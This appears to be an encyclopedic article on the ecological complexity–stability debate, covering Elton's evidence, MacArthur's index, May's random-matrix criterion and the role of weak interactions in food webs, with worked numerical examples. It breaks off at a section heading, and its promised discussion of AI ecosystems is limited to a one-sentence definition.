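# Complexity and stability in ecology, and what the debate implies for ecosystems of AI systems

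## What do complexity and stability mean in this debate?

The complexity–stability debate, also known as the diversity–stability debate, is a dispute in ecology over whether communities with many species and many links among them are more or less stable than simple ones. A community is the set of species that live in one place and eat, compete with, shelter or infect one another. The older view, which Dunne traces to at least 1880 in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, held that complexity makes a community more stable. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, challenged it by showing that a large community with random links becomes unstable once it has too many species, or its links are too many or too strong. But later field experiments found that total growth was steadier in grassland plots with more plant species. Researchers have since applied May's mathematics to banking,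 and it raises the same question about AI ecosystems, which are populations of AI models and agents that affect one another directly or through shared data, markets or infrastructure.

The dispute lasted partly because "complexity" and "stability" each had several meanings. Pimm (1984), in *The complexity and stability of ecosystems*, noted that early studies had found simple ecosystems less stable and later studies had found the opposite, and he blamed the confusion on these multiple meanings. He added that nobody had yet asked most of the possible questions about the relationship.

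### Elton's evidence from farms, islands and forests

The English zoologist Charles Elton argued in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958) that simple communities are more easily upset than rich ones. He meant that populations in simple communities swing more destructively and that invading species get in more easily. He gave six lines of evidence for this.

Two came from theory and the laboratory. Simple equations for one predator and one prey species produce continual fluctuations, even without shocks from the weather. In the 1930s the Russian ecologist G. F. Gause kept pairs of tiny predator and prey species in controlled conditions and found that one or both tended to die out. Giving the prey hiding places only delayed extinction or starved the predator. Gause could keep both species alive only by occasionally adding a few animals from outside, and even then their numbers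 oscillated strongly.

The other four came from field observations. Small islands, which have few native species, seemed easier to invade than continents. Outbreaks and invasions happened most often on cultivated land, where farmers grow foreign plants in near-monoculture and kill much of the other life there. Tropical rain forest seemed free of insect outbreaks. Elton recalled explaining his ideas about outbreaks to three visiting forest officers, and one of them said the question did not concern them because their forests had no outbreaks.

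Orchards supplied the most detailed evidence. In Nova Scotia, growers changed the chemical make-up of a spray against apple scab, a fungus. The old spray had killed scale insects along with one of their enemies and one of their parasites. The new one still killed the enemy and the parasite but spared the scale insects, which multiplied enormously. DDT had a similar effect on the European red mite because it killed the mite's enemies without controlling the mite. At least forty-five species of insects and mites preyed on the red mite in Essex orchards alone.

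Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020) point out in *Foreword to Chapter Eight* that Elton later withdrew the claim about tropical outbreaks as more data came in. He came to think that outbreaks had seemed scarce only because so much of the forest was still undisturbed. They also report that having more native species can go with either more or less resistance to invaders, depending on the site, the group of organisms and the scale of the study. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because equations showing that two species fluctuate do not establish whether adding more species would reduce the fluctuations. The orchard evidence is closer to an experiment, but the sprays removed particular enemies of particular pests, which is different from lowering the number of species as such. Elton acknowledged that a short summary of evidence could "only introduce a point of view, not prove it".

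### MacArthur's paths of energy

Three years before Elton's book, the American ecologist Robert MacArthur had proposed a mechanism to support the same intuition in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability* (1955). He treated the food web, the network of who eats whom, as a set of channels through which energy moves from plants to top predators.

MacArthur called a community stable to the extent that an abnormal abundance of one species leaves the others unchanged. When a species becomes abnormally common, its predators share the surplus if it has many of them, and no single prey species suffers too much if it eats many kinds. When it becomes scarce, predators with other foods will eat less of it and keep up their own numbers. In both cases, the rest of the community changes less when energy can flow through more routes.

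To put a number on this, he took the share pᵢ of energy that follows each complete path i through the web and defined

stability = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

the formula that measures entropy in physics and information in communication theory. A single food chain has one path with p = 1 and scores zero. Four equally used paths score log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. Four paths of which one carries 70% of the energy and the others 10% each score only 0.94, so the index rewards an even spread as well as a large number. A community can reach a given score with many specialists or with fewer species that each eat a wide range of foods. MacArthur suggested that this might explain why arctic communities, with few species, vary so much: even broad diets cannot supply enough paths.

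MacArthur chose his formula so that stability would be lowest when each species has one predator and one prey, and would rise as links are added. Because he built this relationship into the formula, the formula cannot be used as evidence that more links bring more stability. He was open about this, and wrote that the intuitive meaning of stability is ambiguous, since one could measure the average change across species, the largest change, or a weighted mixture.

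The same paper also proves that all populations settle at fixed levels if the energy supply is constant, energy spends a constant time in each species, and each population simply follows its food supply. Real populations often fluctuate, so at least one of these conditions must fail. The third fails when predators eat too many of their prey and then starve, which is the same feedback that drives the two-species equations Elton cited. Whether extra species damp or amplify this feedback depends on rates of change, which the index leaves out because it only counts paths.

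### A community of two species

A small example is enough to introduce the tools for that question. Two grasses compete in a meadow, with abundances x and y in some convenient unit. The first grows at the rate x(3 − 2x − y) per year and the second at y(3 − x − 2y). These are Lotka–Volterra equations, in which each species' growth rate per unit of abundance depends linearly on the abundances of all the species. When both grasses are scarce, each has a per-unit growth rate of about 3. Each additional unit of a grass lowers its own per-unit rate by 2 and its competitor's by 1.

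An equilibrium is a state in which nothing changes. Here both brackets must be zero, which gives x = 1 and y = 1. Ecologists call an equilibrium feasible when every abundance is positive, as both are here.

Now raise x slightly, to 1.1. The first grass then changes at 1.1 × (3 − 2.2 − 1) = −0.22, close to −2 times the displacement of 0.1. The second changes at −0.1, or −1 times the displacement. Raising y gives the mirror image. The community matrix collects these numbers:

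| | effect of more x | effect of more y |
|---|---|---|
| on the growth of x | −2 | −1 |
| on the growth of y | −1 | −2 |

The diagonal entries show self-limitation, the rate d at which each grass damps its own departures from equilibrium, which here is 2. The other entries show the interactions between species.

A small disturbance to this equilibrium fades. If both grasses start 0.1 above equilibrium, each changes at (−2 − 1) × 0.1 = −0.3, so the displacement shrinks at rate 3. If one starts 0.1 above and the other 0.1 below, the first changes at −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the displacement shrinks at rate 1. Any small disturbance is a mixture of these two patterns. Their rates, −3 and −1, are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Both are negative, so the equilibrium is locally stable, meaning that the system returns to it after any sufficiently small disturbance. With predators and prey, the eigenvalues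 are often complex numbers. The imaginary part then describes an oscillation, and the real part determines whether it grows or dies away.

Stronger competition can make the equilibrium unstable. Suppose the effect of each grass on the other rises from 1 to 3, and the growth rate on open ground rises from 3 to 5 so that the equilibrium stays at 1 and 1. Equal displacements now fade at rate 5. For opposite displacements of 0.1, the sum is −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, which gives an eigenvalue of +1, so the gap between the grasses widens. The grass with a slight lead drives out the other and settles at 2.5. An equilibrium is unstable if even one eigenvalue is positive, however fast the other patterns fade.

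For larger communities ecologists describe complexity with a few summary numbers. Species richness, S, is the number of species. Connectance, C, is the share of possible links that exist. Interaction strength, σ, is the typical size of one species' effect on another. The lecture *Stability of large ecological communities*, which sets out May's model, draws the nonzero effects at random around a mean of zero and takes σ as their standard deviation. (Two grasses are too few for such a statistic: both effects in the first example are simply −1.)

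These numbers need not rise together. Ten species have 90 possible effects on one another, since each can act on nine others. If each species is affected by two others, 20 of the 90 effects exist and C is about 0.22. If the community doubles to twenty species and each is still affected by two others, 40 of 380 possible effects exist and C falls to about 0.11. The second community is twice as complex when measured by species richness but half as complex when measured by connectance. An experimenter who sows more species in a plot changes S, and may also change C and σ without measuring either.

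### Six properties under one name

"Stability" is harder to define than "complexity". In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, Grimm and Wissel (1997) collected more than 160 definitions of 70 different stability concepts from the literature. They advised ecologists to state which stability property they mean and in which ecological situation, to separate the scientific content of a claim from the wish for a general law.

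Most of the debate needs only the five concepts that Pimm treats in *The Balance of Nature?*: stability in the strict sense, resilience, variability, persistence and resistance. A system is either stable in the strict sense or not, depending on the sign of its eigenvalues. Pimm uses resilience to mean how fast a system returns after a disturbance. If the first pair of grasses is slightly disturbed, the slower rate, 1 a year, governs the last stage of recovery. Resistance is how little a system changes when disturbed, and ecologists often apply the word to communities that keep invaders out. Variability is the size of fluctuations over time relative to the mean, usually measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It is convenient in the field because, unlike the other measures, it doesn't require a single identifiable shock.

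Persistence means only that the species are still there after a given time. A predator and its prey may cycle for centuries, in which case both persist although neither is constant. A sixth property, robustness to the loss of a species, concerns what happens to the others after one disappears. If the second grass vanishes from the first meadow, the first grass survives and rises from 1 to 1.5. A predator that eats only one kind of prey would disappear if that prey did.

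"Resilience" has a second meaning that conflicts with the first. Folke (2004) cites the ecologist C. S. Holling's 1973 definition, the size of disturbance a system can take before it shifts into a different state. In the example of the strongly competing grasses, once the first grass has won and stands at 2.5, the meadow returns quickly after a small disturbance. But if a disturbance leaves the second grass even slightly more abundant than the first, the second takes over for good. Holling's measure is the distance to that tipping line, and you can't work it out from the speed of return near 2.5. *Return times and resilience* similarly argues that the long recoveries that come with a loss of Holling's resilience arise near the boundary between states, where the system lingers, and not near the stable equilibrium. From here on, resilience means speed of return.

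### When two measures disagree

Suppose a drought pushes meadow A 50% away from equilibrium and meadow B only 5%. A then returns at a rate of 1 per year and B at 0.2 per year, so after t years they are 50e^(−t)% and 5e^(−0.2t)% away from equilibrium.

| Years after the drought | Departure of A | Departure of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 18.4% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
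| 5 | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Meadow A is five times as resilient, and meadow B is ten times as resistant. The two curves cross when e^(0.8t) = 10, which gives t = ln 10 / 0.8, or about 2.9 years. Until then, meadow A is further from equilibrium, even though it is more resilient.

Which meadow is more stable depends on what a person can tolerate. A farmer who needs the meadow within 10% of normal has to wait 1.6 years for A but doesn't have to wait for B, which stays within that range throughout. A botanist who counts recovery as a return to within 1% waits 3.9 years for A and 8 for B. The departures from normal over the whole recovery add up to 50 percentage-point-years for A (50 divided by 1) and 25 for B (5 divided by 0.2), so A's total disruption is twice B's.

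The meadows can be compared in a third way, by their variability. Suppose random weather constantly disturbs both meadows, and each shock moves A ten times as far as B. In a system this simple, the standard deviation of the fluctuations is proportional to the size of the shocks divided by the square root of the return rate. B's slower return makes its fluctuations √5, or about 2.2, times larger than they would be at A's rate, but its shocks are ten times smaller. A therefore fluctuates about 4.5 times as much as B, even though it recovers faster.

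The formula also shows that the measures are not independent, since variability depends on both resistance and return speed. In *On the dimensionality of ecological stability* (2013), Donohue and colleagues measured several components of stability at once in a field experiment. They found that the components overlapped considerably, so fewer independent quantities were needed to describe the results than if the components had been unrelated. However, strong disturbances changed the relationships among the components and sometimes broke them. An ecologist who measures only one component therefore cannot safely infer the rest, especially after a severe shock.

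### Single populations and whole communities

A second ambiguity is whether stability refers to each population or to the community as a whole. Suppose one grass does well in wet years and another in dry years, so that each alternates between 150 and 50 units, in opposite years. Each population has a coefficient of variation of 50%, but their total stays at 200 and has a coefficient of zero. Two researchers could therefore both measure the same field correctly and disagree about whether it is stable, if one counted plants of a single species and the other weighed all the hay.

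The community matrix of the competing grasses contains the same split. Displacements in the same direction change the total. They faded at rate 3 in the first meadow and 5 in the second, which are the growth rates on open ground, and the strength of competition has no separate effect on these rates. Displacements in opposite directions change the balance between species but not the total, and they went from fading to growing when competition became strong. As a result, one of the two grasses was lost, though the total rose from 2 to 2.5. Ives, Gross and Klug, in *Stability and variability in competitive communities*, found something similar for fluctuations. In their analyses, competition and the number of species could affect the variability of individual species but not that of the whole community. Differences in how species responded to the environment could make the whole community less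 variable.

The two sides of the debate often meant different things by stability. May's criterion requires every pattern of displacement to fade, including those that merely shift abundance from one species to another, so a community could fail it while its total biomass stayed steady. The grassland experiments tracked total plant biomass over years of changing weather. McCann (2000) reports that in such experiments more diverse communities had a steadier total, but diversity had little influence on the variability of single populations.

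McCann describes a further mismatch in how theorists and field workers thought about change. Theorists mostly assumed an equilibrium at which nothing varies unless disturbed. Field workers saw populations that never stopped varying, so they used variability as their measure of stability. Even when both groups studied the same species, their results did not bear directly on each other.

More experiments of the same kind would not have closed the gap. Ives and Carpenter's *Stability and Diversity of Ecosystems* (2007) argues that the relationship between diversity and stability depends on the type of stability. A growing number of studies had found positive relationships by then, but they had concentrated on a few types of stability and rarely identified the mechanism behind the relationships they found.

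The distinction also limits how far the grassland results support Elton against May. Elton's case rested largely on outbreaks of single species, such as scale insects on apple bark, and a total can stay steady while the species that make it up swing violently. The experiments therefore gave little support to his claim about single populations, and May's mathematics still counted against it.

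## Why does a random ecosystem become unstable as it grows?

May's mathematics built on a computer experiment. In 1970 M. R. Gardner and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby simulated systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables, each of which would return to its resting value on its own. They connected the variables at random and measured how often the whole system was stable as they raised the connectance, C. The systems tended to stay stable up to a critical connectance and then suddenly became unstable.

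Ten variables are few for an ecosystem, and the simulations did not provide a rule for where the critical point would lie with a hundred species or a thousand. May worked out such a rule in 1972, in a paper of less than two pages. Dunne notes that most ecologists at the time were unconvinced of the value of mathematical approaches.

### How May built a random community

May began with S species whose abundances follow some set of equations. He did not specify the equations, which could be as nonlinear as anyone liked, but he assumed that they have an equilibrium. Close to an equilibrium a smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so the rate at which each displacement changes is nearly a weighted sum of all the displacements:

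dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ.

Here xᵢ is the displacement of species i from its equilibrium abundance, and aᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on the growth of species i. The numbers aᵢⱼ form the community matrix, which had four entries for the two grasses. For 100 species it has 10,000 entries, which are impractical to specify one by one.

May filled in the matrix at random instead. He set every diagonal entry to −1, so that each species alone would return to equilibrium at the same rate. (Later authors use −d to allow any strength of self-limitation.) He drew the other entries independently. Each is zero with probability 1 − C and otherwise comes from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so helpful and harmful effects balance on average.

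The randomness enters only when the matrix entries are chosen. Once they are chosen, the community's behaviour follows exactly from its matrix, and the randomness does not represent weather or other shocks. May asked what share of the communities built this way would be stable.

### Why the eigenvalues fill a disc

Self-limitation aside, if every species is displaced by one unit, some upwards and some downwards, each species feels the effects of about SC others. These effects would add up to roughly σSC if they all pushed in the same direction, but their signs are random, so most of them cancel, and the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. With 25 links of strength 0.3, the total push is about 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, compared with 7.5 if all the effects had the same sign.

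The interactions thus turn displacements of typical size 1 into pushes of typical size σ√(SC). Applying the matrix again multiplies the typical size by the same factor. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a pattern that it otherwise leaves unchanged. After many multiplications, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues dominate, so those eigenvalues have a size of about σ√(SC).

Since eigenvalues can be complex, one can plot them on a plane, with the real part running horizontally and the imaginary part vertically. The cancellation argument gives the greatest distance from the centre. The shape follows from a standard identity: the squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ over all i and j. In May's matrices these products are positive as often as negative, so their sum is close to zero, which requires the eigenvalues to spread as far vertically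 as horizontally. The full result is the circular law, which *Stability of large ecological communities* uses to derive May's formula: as S grows, the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius σ√(SC). (If the two effects within a pair are correlated, the disc becomes an ellipse.)

Self-limitation now comes back in. Subtracting d from every diagonal entry lowers every eigenvalue by d, so the disc keeps its shape and moves to the left until its centre is at −d. Its rightmost point is at −d + σ√(SC). A community is stable if this point is below zero, which gives May's criterion:

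σ√(SC) < d.

May took the method from the physicist Eugene Wigner, who studied random matrices in the 1950s to understand the energy levels of large atomic nuclei (Baron 2026, *Random matrix theory*). May had to adapt the argument because his matrices, unlike Wigner's, were not symmetric. Mathematicians did not complete the general proof of the circular law until 2010.

The criterion also explains why Gardner and Ashby saw such a sudden change. In a community of four species, stability depends heavily on chance, because one random draw may contain few links and the next several strong ones. A matrix for 1,000 species has a million entries, and totals over so many random numbers barely differ from one draw to the next. Nearly all communities of that size therefore have their rightmost eigenvalue close to −d + σ√(SC), so almost all are stable just inside the limit and almost none just outside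 it. The derivation assumes that S is large, but May found that it came within 30% of Gardner and Ashby's results even for four variables. In large communities, the limit depends on the mean and standard deviation of the interaction strengths but not on the shape of their distribution.

### A worked example

Suppose that d = 1 per year, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.3. The criterion requires 0.3 × √(0.1 × S) to be below 1, so S must be below about 111.

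With 50 species, the rightmost eigenvalue is −1 + 0.3 × √5, or about −0.33. Small disturbances fade, and the most persistent of them halves in about 2.1 years, compared with 0.7 years for a species on its own. With 100 species, the eigenvalue is −0.05 and halving takes about 13.5 years, so the community loses most of its resilience before it becomes unstable. With 200 species, the eigenvalue is about +0.34, and some small disturbances double about every two years, even though each species would be stable on its own.

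The limit of 111 species applies to a typical community of this kind, but a particular community of 105 species could be unstable, and one of 120 could be stable.

### Links per species

The number of species appears in the criterion only as part of the product SC, which is roughly the number of links per species. In the example, the criterion requires SC < 1/0.3², or fewer than about 11 links per species, however many species there are.

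The community in the example crossed the limit because its connectance stayed at 0.1 as it grew, so each species gained links. The table compares it with a community in which each species has five links regardless of the community's size.

| Species | Links per species if C stays at 0.1 | Rightmost eigenvalue | C if each species keeps 5 links | Rightmost eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | −0.33 | 0.1 | −0.33 |
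| 100 | 10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| 200 | 20 | +0.34 | 0.025 | −0.33 |
| 400 | 40 | +0.90 | 0.0125 | −0.33 |

In May's model, adding species destabilizes a random community only if links per species also rise or interactions grow stronger. Counts from real food webs suggest that connectance falls as species are added, but not fast enough to keep links per species (SC) constant. If so, larger webs must either be closer to the stability limit or have weaker interactions.

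The last column of the table relies on the circular law, which is exact only as SC becomes large. When each species has only a few links, stability also depends on where those links are. *Dynamical systems on large networks with predator-prey interactions are stable* (2020) distinguishes one-way links, where one species affects another but not the reverse, from two-way links with equal effects. With one-way links, a random network of any size can be stable as long as the average number of links per species stays finite. With two-way links, the largest number of links on any single species must stay finite too. May's recipe is closer to the one-way case because it sets each entry independently, so when C is small, a link in one direction seldom has a partner in the other.

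Two-way links make stability harder to maintain because a single well-connected species can destabilize a community. Suppose a species has k partners, and that within each pair the two effects are equal, with strength 0.3. Alone, this group has a rightmost eigenvalue of −1 + 0.3√k, which turns positive at 12 partners. In a random network with an average of five partners, about one species in 180 has 12 or more. A community of 50 will probably contain none, while one of 1,000 will contain five or six, so the larger community will probably be unstable even though the average is the same. If the two effects in each pair had opposite signs, as between predator and prey, the same group would only oscillate, and some sparse networks of that kind stay stable at any size. *Local sign stability and its implications for spectra of sparse random graphs* (2023) limits this exception to sparse networks.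 In dense ones, the pattern of signs does not alter how the leading eigenvalue scales with system size.

Patil and Meena (2026), in *Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem*, also find that highly connected components, or hubs, largely determine stability. Their test uses one disc for each row of the matrix, centred on the diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries. Every eigenvalue must lie in at least one disc, so the system is certainly stable if every disc lies to the left of zero. In simulated networks of 2,000 nodes, with six links per node on average and a few large hubs, the leading eigenvalue fell inside the biggest hub's disc whether the system was stable, unstable or borderline.

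The upper bound given by the discs can be far above the actual eigenvalue. In one unstable network, the bound was 351 and the true value was 11. The discs also ignore cancellation between positive and negative effects. This matters little in Patil and Meena's simulations, where all the effects between nodes are positive, but it matters a great deal in May's model. If every effect in the worked example is exactly +0.3 or −0.3, the disc test guarantees stability only when no species is affected by more than three others. May's criterion allows about 11 others because it relies on random signs cancelling.

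### What the result assumes

Unlike any real food web, May's model places interactions at random and draws the two effects within each pair independently. If positive and negative effects are equally likely, half of the interacting pairs are predator and prey, a quarter are competitors and a quarter help each other. Either species in a predator-prey pair is equally likely to be the predator.

The assumption that effects average zero matters because it lets positive and negative effects on a species largely cancel. Suppose that the effects in the 50-species example averaged +0.25, as they might among species that help one another. If all species rise by one unit together, the combined effect of the others on each species is about 0.25 × 4.9, or 1.2, which exceeds its self-limitation of 1. The community is therefore unstable, even though the disc still lies wholly to the left of zero. One eigenvalue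 has moved out of the disc, and it grows in proportion to SC instead of its square root. A negative average moves this eigenvalue to the left, where it doesn't cause instability.

Equal self-limitation is hard to reconcile with the equations ecologists commonly use. In a Lotka–Volterra model, every entry in a species' row of the community matrix is multiplied by that species' abundance. The first grass had a self-limitation of 2 at an abundance of 1, but at an abundance of 0.1 it would have been 0.2. Most communities contain many rare species, so d should differ widely among species, and so should the strength of other species' effects on them.

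May also assumed that the community has an equilibrium at which every species survives. But randomly chosen growth rates and interactions may give some species a negative abundance at equilibrium. No real community could have such an equilibrium, so the question of its stability doesn't arise.

Finally, the criterion covers only small disturbances. *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition* (2015) cites a theorem that justifies the straight-line approximation near a typical equilibrium. But the approximation cannot show how large a disturbance a stable community would survive, or what an unstable community does after it leaves its equilibrium. The unstable community might lose a species, as the strongly competing grasses did, or settle into cycles in which every species persists.

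Simulations give some evidence on this last point. *Evidence of universality for the May-Wigner stability theorem for random networks* reports on networks of randomly coupled nonlinear equations, some of them chaotic, and counts the nodes that survive in the long run. No node has to be near an equilibrium. Extinction was more likely when nodes had more interactions or stronger ones, and the probability of survival agreed closely with May's criterion. This makes it less likely that May's result holds only for small disturbances. The networks were still random, so the simulations don't test the assumption about structure.

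### What May concluded

May concluded that complexity alone cannot be what stabilizes rich ecosystems. He did not infer that they are unstable, since rain forests exist. In the 1972 paper he also drew two conclusions about what stable communities should look like, but warned that both had only qualitative value.

A community can have more links without becoming less stable if those links are weaker. Two communities with the same number of species are about equally stable if σ²C is the same in both, where σ is the typical interaction strength and C is the connectance. With interactions half as strong, a community can therefore have four times the connectance. This implies that species that interact with many others should do so weakly, and May noted that the ecologist Ramón Margalef had already reported such a tendency in nature.

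The other is that interactions should be arranged in blocks. Using Gardner and Ashby's computations, May compared two ways of arranging 12 species. With 15% connectance spread over the whole community, the probability of stability was essentially zero. With the same number of links divided among three separate groups of four species, each with 45% connectance, the probability was 35%.

The block example is weaker than it looks, because the product SC is 1.8 in both arrangements (12 × 0.15 and 4 × 0.45), so May's criterion puts them at the same distance from the limit. With Gardner and Ashby's values, σ² = 1/3 and an average self-limitation of 0.55, both are beyond it. The blocks do better because the transition from stability to instability is gradual in very small systems, so a system beyond the limit can still be stable by chance. Each block needs only about a 70% chance of stability for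 all three to be stable 35% of the time. If the blocks were large, this advantage would disappear unless links per species also fell.

May developed the argument in a book the following year, *Stability and Complexity in Model Ecosystems*. He wanted ecologists to look for the "devious strategies of nature", a phrase Baron quotes, behind enduring systems. The ecologist Stefano Allesina reasons similarly in UChicago Medicine's *A classic model for ecological stability revised, 40 years later*, arguing that if complex communities are mathematically so improbable and yet exist, nature must have some way around the limit. Baron describes May's model as a null model, a baseline without special structure, and as a counterexample to the belief that a more intricate network absorbs shocks more easily. Because one counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule, the model need not resemble a real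 ecosystem for that purpose.

### Thorne's test without random matrices

*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026), a reanalysis that reuses the title of May's paper, examines how particular communities might avoid this instability. It replaces random matrices with a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. The method looks for a single number that measures how far the community is from equilibrium. If that number always falls, every small disturbance must die out. Thorne builds the number from the squares and products of the displacements from equilibrium, with weights that the researcher chooses. Since the 1990s, computers have been able to search for suitable weights efficiently.

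Rabbits and foxes make a simple illustration. Let x and y be their displacements from equilibrium, and suppose

dx/dt = −x − 3y and dy/dt = 0.3x − y.

Both species have a self-limitation of 1, and foxes harm rabbits ten times as much as rabbits benefit foxes. Let x and y be the displacements of rabbits and foxes from equilibrium. The community is stable because a weighted measure of its distance from equilibrium, V = x² + 10y², always falls. Giving the foxes' squared displacement ten times the weight makes the terms that link the two species cancel, which leaves dV/dt = −2x² − 20y², or −2V. Because V is made of squares, the displacements shrink at half its rate, which is 1 per year. The unweighted measure, x² + y², can rise at first, as it does when there is one unit too many rabbits and one too few foxes.

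Thorne sets out three versions of the test. The first weights all species equally, so an exchange between predator and prey matters only through the difference between what the predator gains and what the prey loses. If foxes gained exactly what rabbits lost, the exchange would not threaten stability, however strong it was. The web can be unstable only if its imbalances together outweigh the weakest self-limitation of any species. The second version gives each species its own weight, as in the example, so that unequal gains and losses can also balance. The third also gives a guaranteed rate of recovery, so it measures resilience as well as stability. All three allow self-limitation to differ between species and apply to any particular matrix, random or not.

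May's result still holds. If the weights can be chosen freely, suitable weights exist exactly when all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the test gives the same answer as May's for the same matrix. Random communities with the values in the worked example still become unstable at about 111 species. The version with equal weights is stricter and fails for many stable communities, so it can confirm stability in the same random communities only up to about 56 species.

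Balancing predator and prey does not by itself remove the effect of size either. A hundred species have a hundred weights, one each, but if each species has five partners, there are 250 pairs to balance, and in general no set of weights can balance them all. The remaining imbalances can add up as the number of links grows.

In his abstract, Thorne presents the analysis as countering the broad conclusion that started the debate. In his closing discussion, he says that it does not negate May's results, which he reads as describing how stability typically fails in unstructured systems. The mathematics supports only this more modest reading. It limits May's result to communities without special structure, which is close to the scope May gave it himself. Thorne does not show how the rate of recovery changes as communities grow. He also does not apply the test to a real food web, which would require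 measuring which species affect which others, and how strongly.

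## How do weak interactions and self-limitation stabilize food webs?

Under May's criterion, a complex food web is more likely to be stable when σ, the standard deviation of its interaction strengths, is small. *Variability in Interaction Strength and Implications for Biodiversity* (Kokkoris, Jansen and colleagues, 2002) reports that field studies in the 1990s found that most interactions are weak and only a few are strong. But those few can make σ large, so the prevalence of weak interactions may not be enough to explain how complex food webs survive.

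Having mostly weak links is not enough to take a web far from the limit set by May's criterion. Suppose that 90% of a web's links have a strength of 0.1, the other 10% have a strength of 1, and the signs are random. The average strength is 0.19, but σ is 0.33. With self-limitation of 1, the criterion allows about 9 links per species. If every link had a strength of 0.19, the limit would be about 27.

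Kokkoris and colleagues found the same in simulations of up to 150 competing species. They counted a community as a success only if its equilibrium was both stable and feasible. Fewer species could coexist when competition was stronger on average or varied more in strength. If weak links stabilize real food webs more than May's formula suggests, the reason must be how they affect strong links or where the strong links are in the web.

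### How a weak link damps an oscillation

The populations of a consumer and its food tend to oscillate when each consumer can eat only so fast. If the food becomes abundant, the consumers are soon eating nearly as fast as they can, so much of the surplus escapes and keeps growing. The consumers then multiply until they eat the food faster than it can regrow, and most of them starve.

McCann, Alan Hastings and Gary Huxel studied this problem in 1998 with models of small food webs. According to Kokkoris and colleagues, weak interactions in these models limited how much energy flowed through a strongly interacting predator–prey pair, which suppressed the pair's destabilizing effect.

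In a simplified example, algae in a pond grow at a rate of 1 when rare and level off at 3.6 units if nothing eats them. Water fleas need 1 unit of algae for their births to match their deaths, and at that density they eat at half their maximum rate. In the standard equations for such a pair, the equilibrium is stable only if the algae would level off below 3 units without the fleas (twice the density at which births match deaths, plus the density at which feeding reaches half its maximum). At 3.6 units, the two populations oscillate indefinitely.

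Suppose snails also remove algae at a rate of 0.2, and the number of snails stays steady because they live mainly on other food. The algae's growth rate when rare falls to 0.8, and without the water fleas they would level off at 3.6 × 0.8 = 2.88 units. This is below the threshold of 3, so the oscillations die out. The snails eat some of the surplus algae that previously let the water fleas multiply rapidly.

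The link can also be too weak or too strong. If the snails removed algae at a rate of 0.1, the algae would level off at 3.24 units and the oscillations would continue. At a rate above about 0.72, too little algae would remain to support any water fleas.

The example depends on the snails' numbers staying steady, but snails that ate only the algae would have booms too. In 2002, Kokkoris and colleagues knew of no experiment showing that any mechanism from the 1998 models stabilizes a community.

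### Strong and weak links in soil food webs

The arrangement of strong and weak links was easier to study than the oscillations, because ecologists could estimate it from data on who eats how much of what. De Ruiter, Neutel and Moore (1995), in *Energetics, Patterns of Interaction Strengths, and Stability in Real Ecosystems*, estimated it for several food webs from natural and farmed soils. They found strong effects of predators on prey near the bottom of the webs and strong effects of prey on predators near the top. This pattern followed directly from the flow of energy through the webs and made them more stable.

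The method turns feeding rates into entries of the community matrix. A predator's effect on its prey is negative, and its size is the amount eaten per year divided by the predator's abundance. The prey's effect on the predator is the amount eaten per year, times the share that the predator converts into its own growth, divided by the prey's abundance. Since predators are usually much scarcer than their prey and convert only part of what they eat, their effect on the prey is on average about a hundred times as large in magnitude as the prey's effect on them.

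In 2002 some of the same researchers explained why the arrangement matters by tracing effects around loops. A loop is a closed chain of effects that visits each of its species once. Its loop weight is the geometric mean of the absolute strengths of its links, which for k links is the kth root of their product. The weight of the heaviest loop in a web approximates the amount of self-limitation sufficient to stabilize the web.

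Take a soil with 40 units of fungi, 2 of nematodes (tiny worms) that eat the fungi, and 2 of mites that eat both. The mites eat each food in proportion to its abundance, so they eat 20 times as much fungus as nematode. Both predators convert 10% of their food into growth. Suitable feeding rates give these effects:

| Feeding link | Effect of eater on eaten | Effect of eaten on eater |
|---|---|---|
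| Nematodes eat fungi | −8 | +0.04 |
| Mites eat fungi | −8 | +0.04 |
| Mites eat nematodes | −0.4 | +0.04 |

In one self-reinforcing loop in this web, more mites lead to fewer nematodes, fewer nematodes lead to more fungi, and more fungi feed more mites. The loop's weight is the cube root of 0.4 × 8 × 0.04, or 0.50. This weight is low because the mites seldom eat nematodes, which are scarce. If every species limits itself equally, the web is stable once self-limitation exceeds 0.17.

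Swapping the strengths of the mites' two links, so that mites affect nematodes strongly and fungi weakly, rearranges the matrix's entries without changing their values, so σ stays the same. But the swap puts the two strong effects of predators on prey in the same loop. The loop's weight rises to 1.37, and the web needs self-limitation of 1.21, about seven times as much as before.

The researchers made the same kind of change to seven documented soil webs by swapping the strengths of randomly chosen predator–prey pairs. They kept the two effects within each pair together and did not change who ate whom. In the observed webs, the long loops with many predator effects were light. After shuffling, long loops tended to be heavier than short ones, and the webs needed much more self-limitation to be stable. The researchers illustrated this with the web from the Central Plains Experimental Range,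 a prairie site in Colorado, and the other six webs gave similar results.

They then took 104 published food webs that had no data on interaction strengths and assumed that total biomass fell by a factor of 20 at each step up the food chain. Complex webs contained longer loops than simple ones but needed about the same self-limitation to be stable. Shuffling the strengths made webs with longer loops less stable. A tenfold fall in biomass per step was roughly enough to produce the stabilizing pattern. The interaction strengths came from the assumed biomass pyramid, so these results show only what such a pyramid would do.

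A later paper, *Feedback spectra of soil food webs across a complexity gradient*, analyzes all the feedbacks in 32 soil webs, including those that arise when dead matter returns to the food supply. The strongest loop involving an omnivore, like the mites in the example, was rarely the strongest self-reinforcing loop in the web. Stability in soil may therefore depend on recycling as well as on who eats whom, although three-species loops were still important in the analysis.

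### A comparison of 116 food webs

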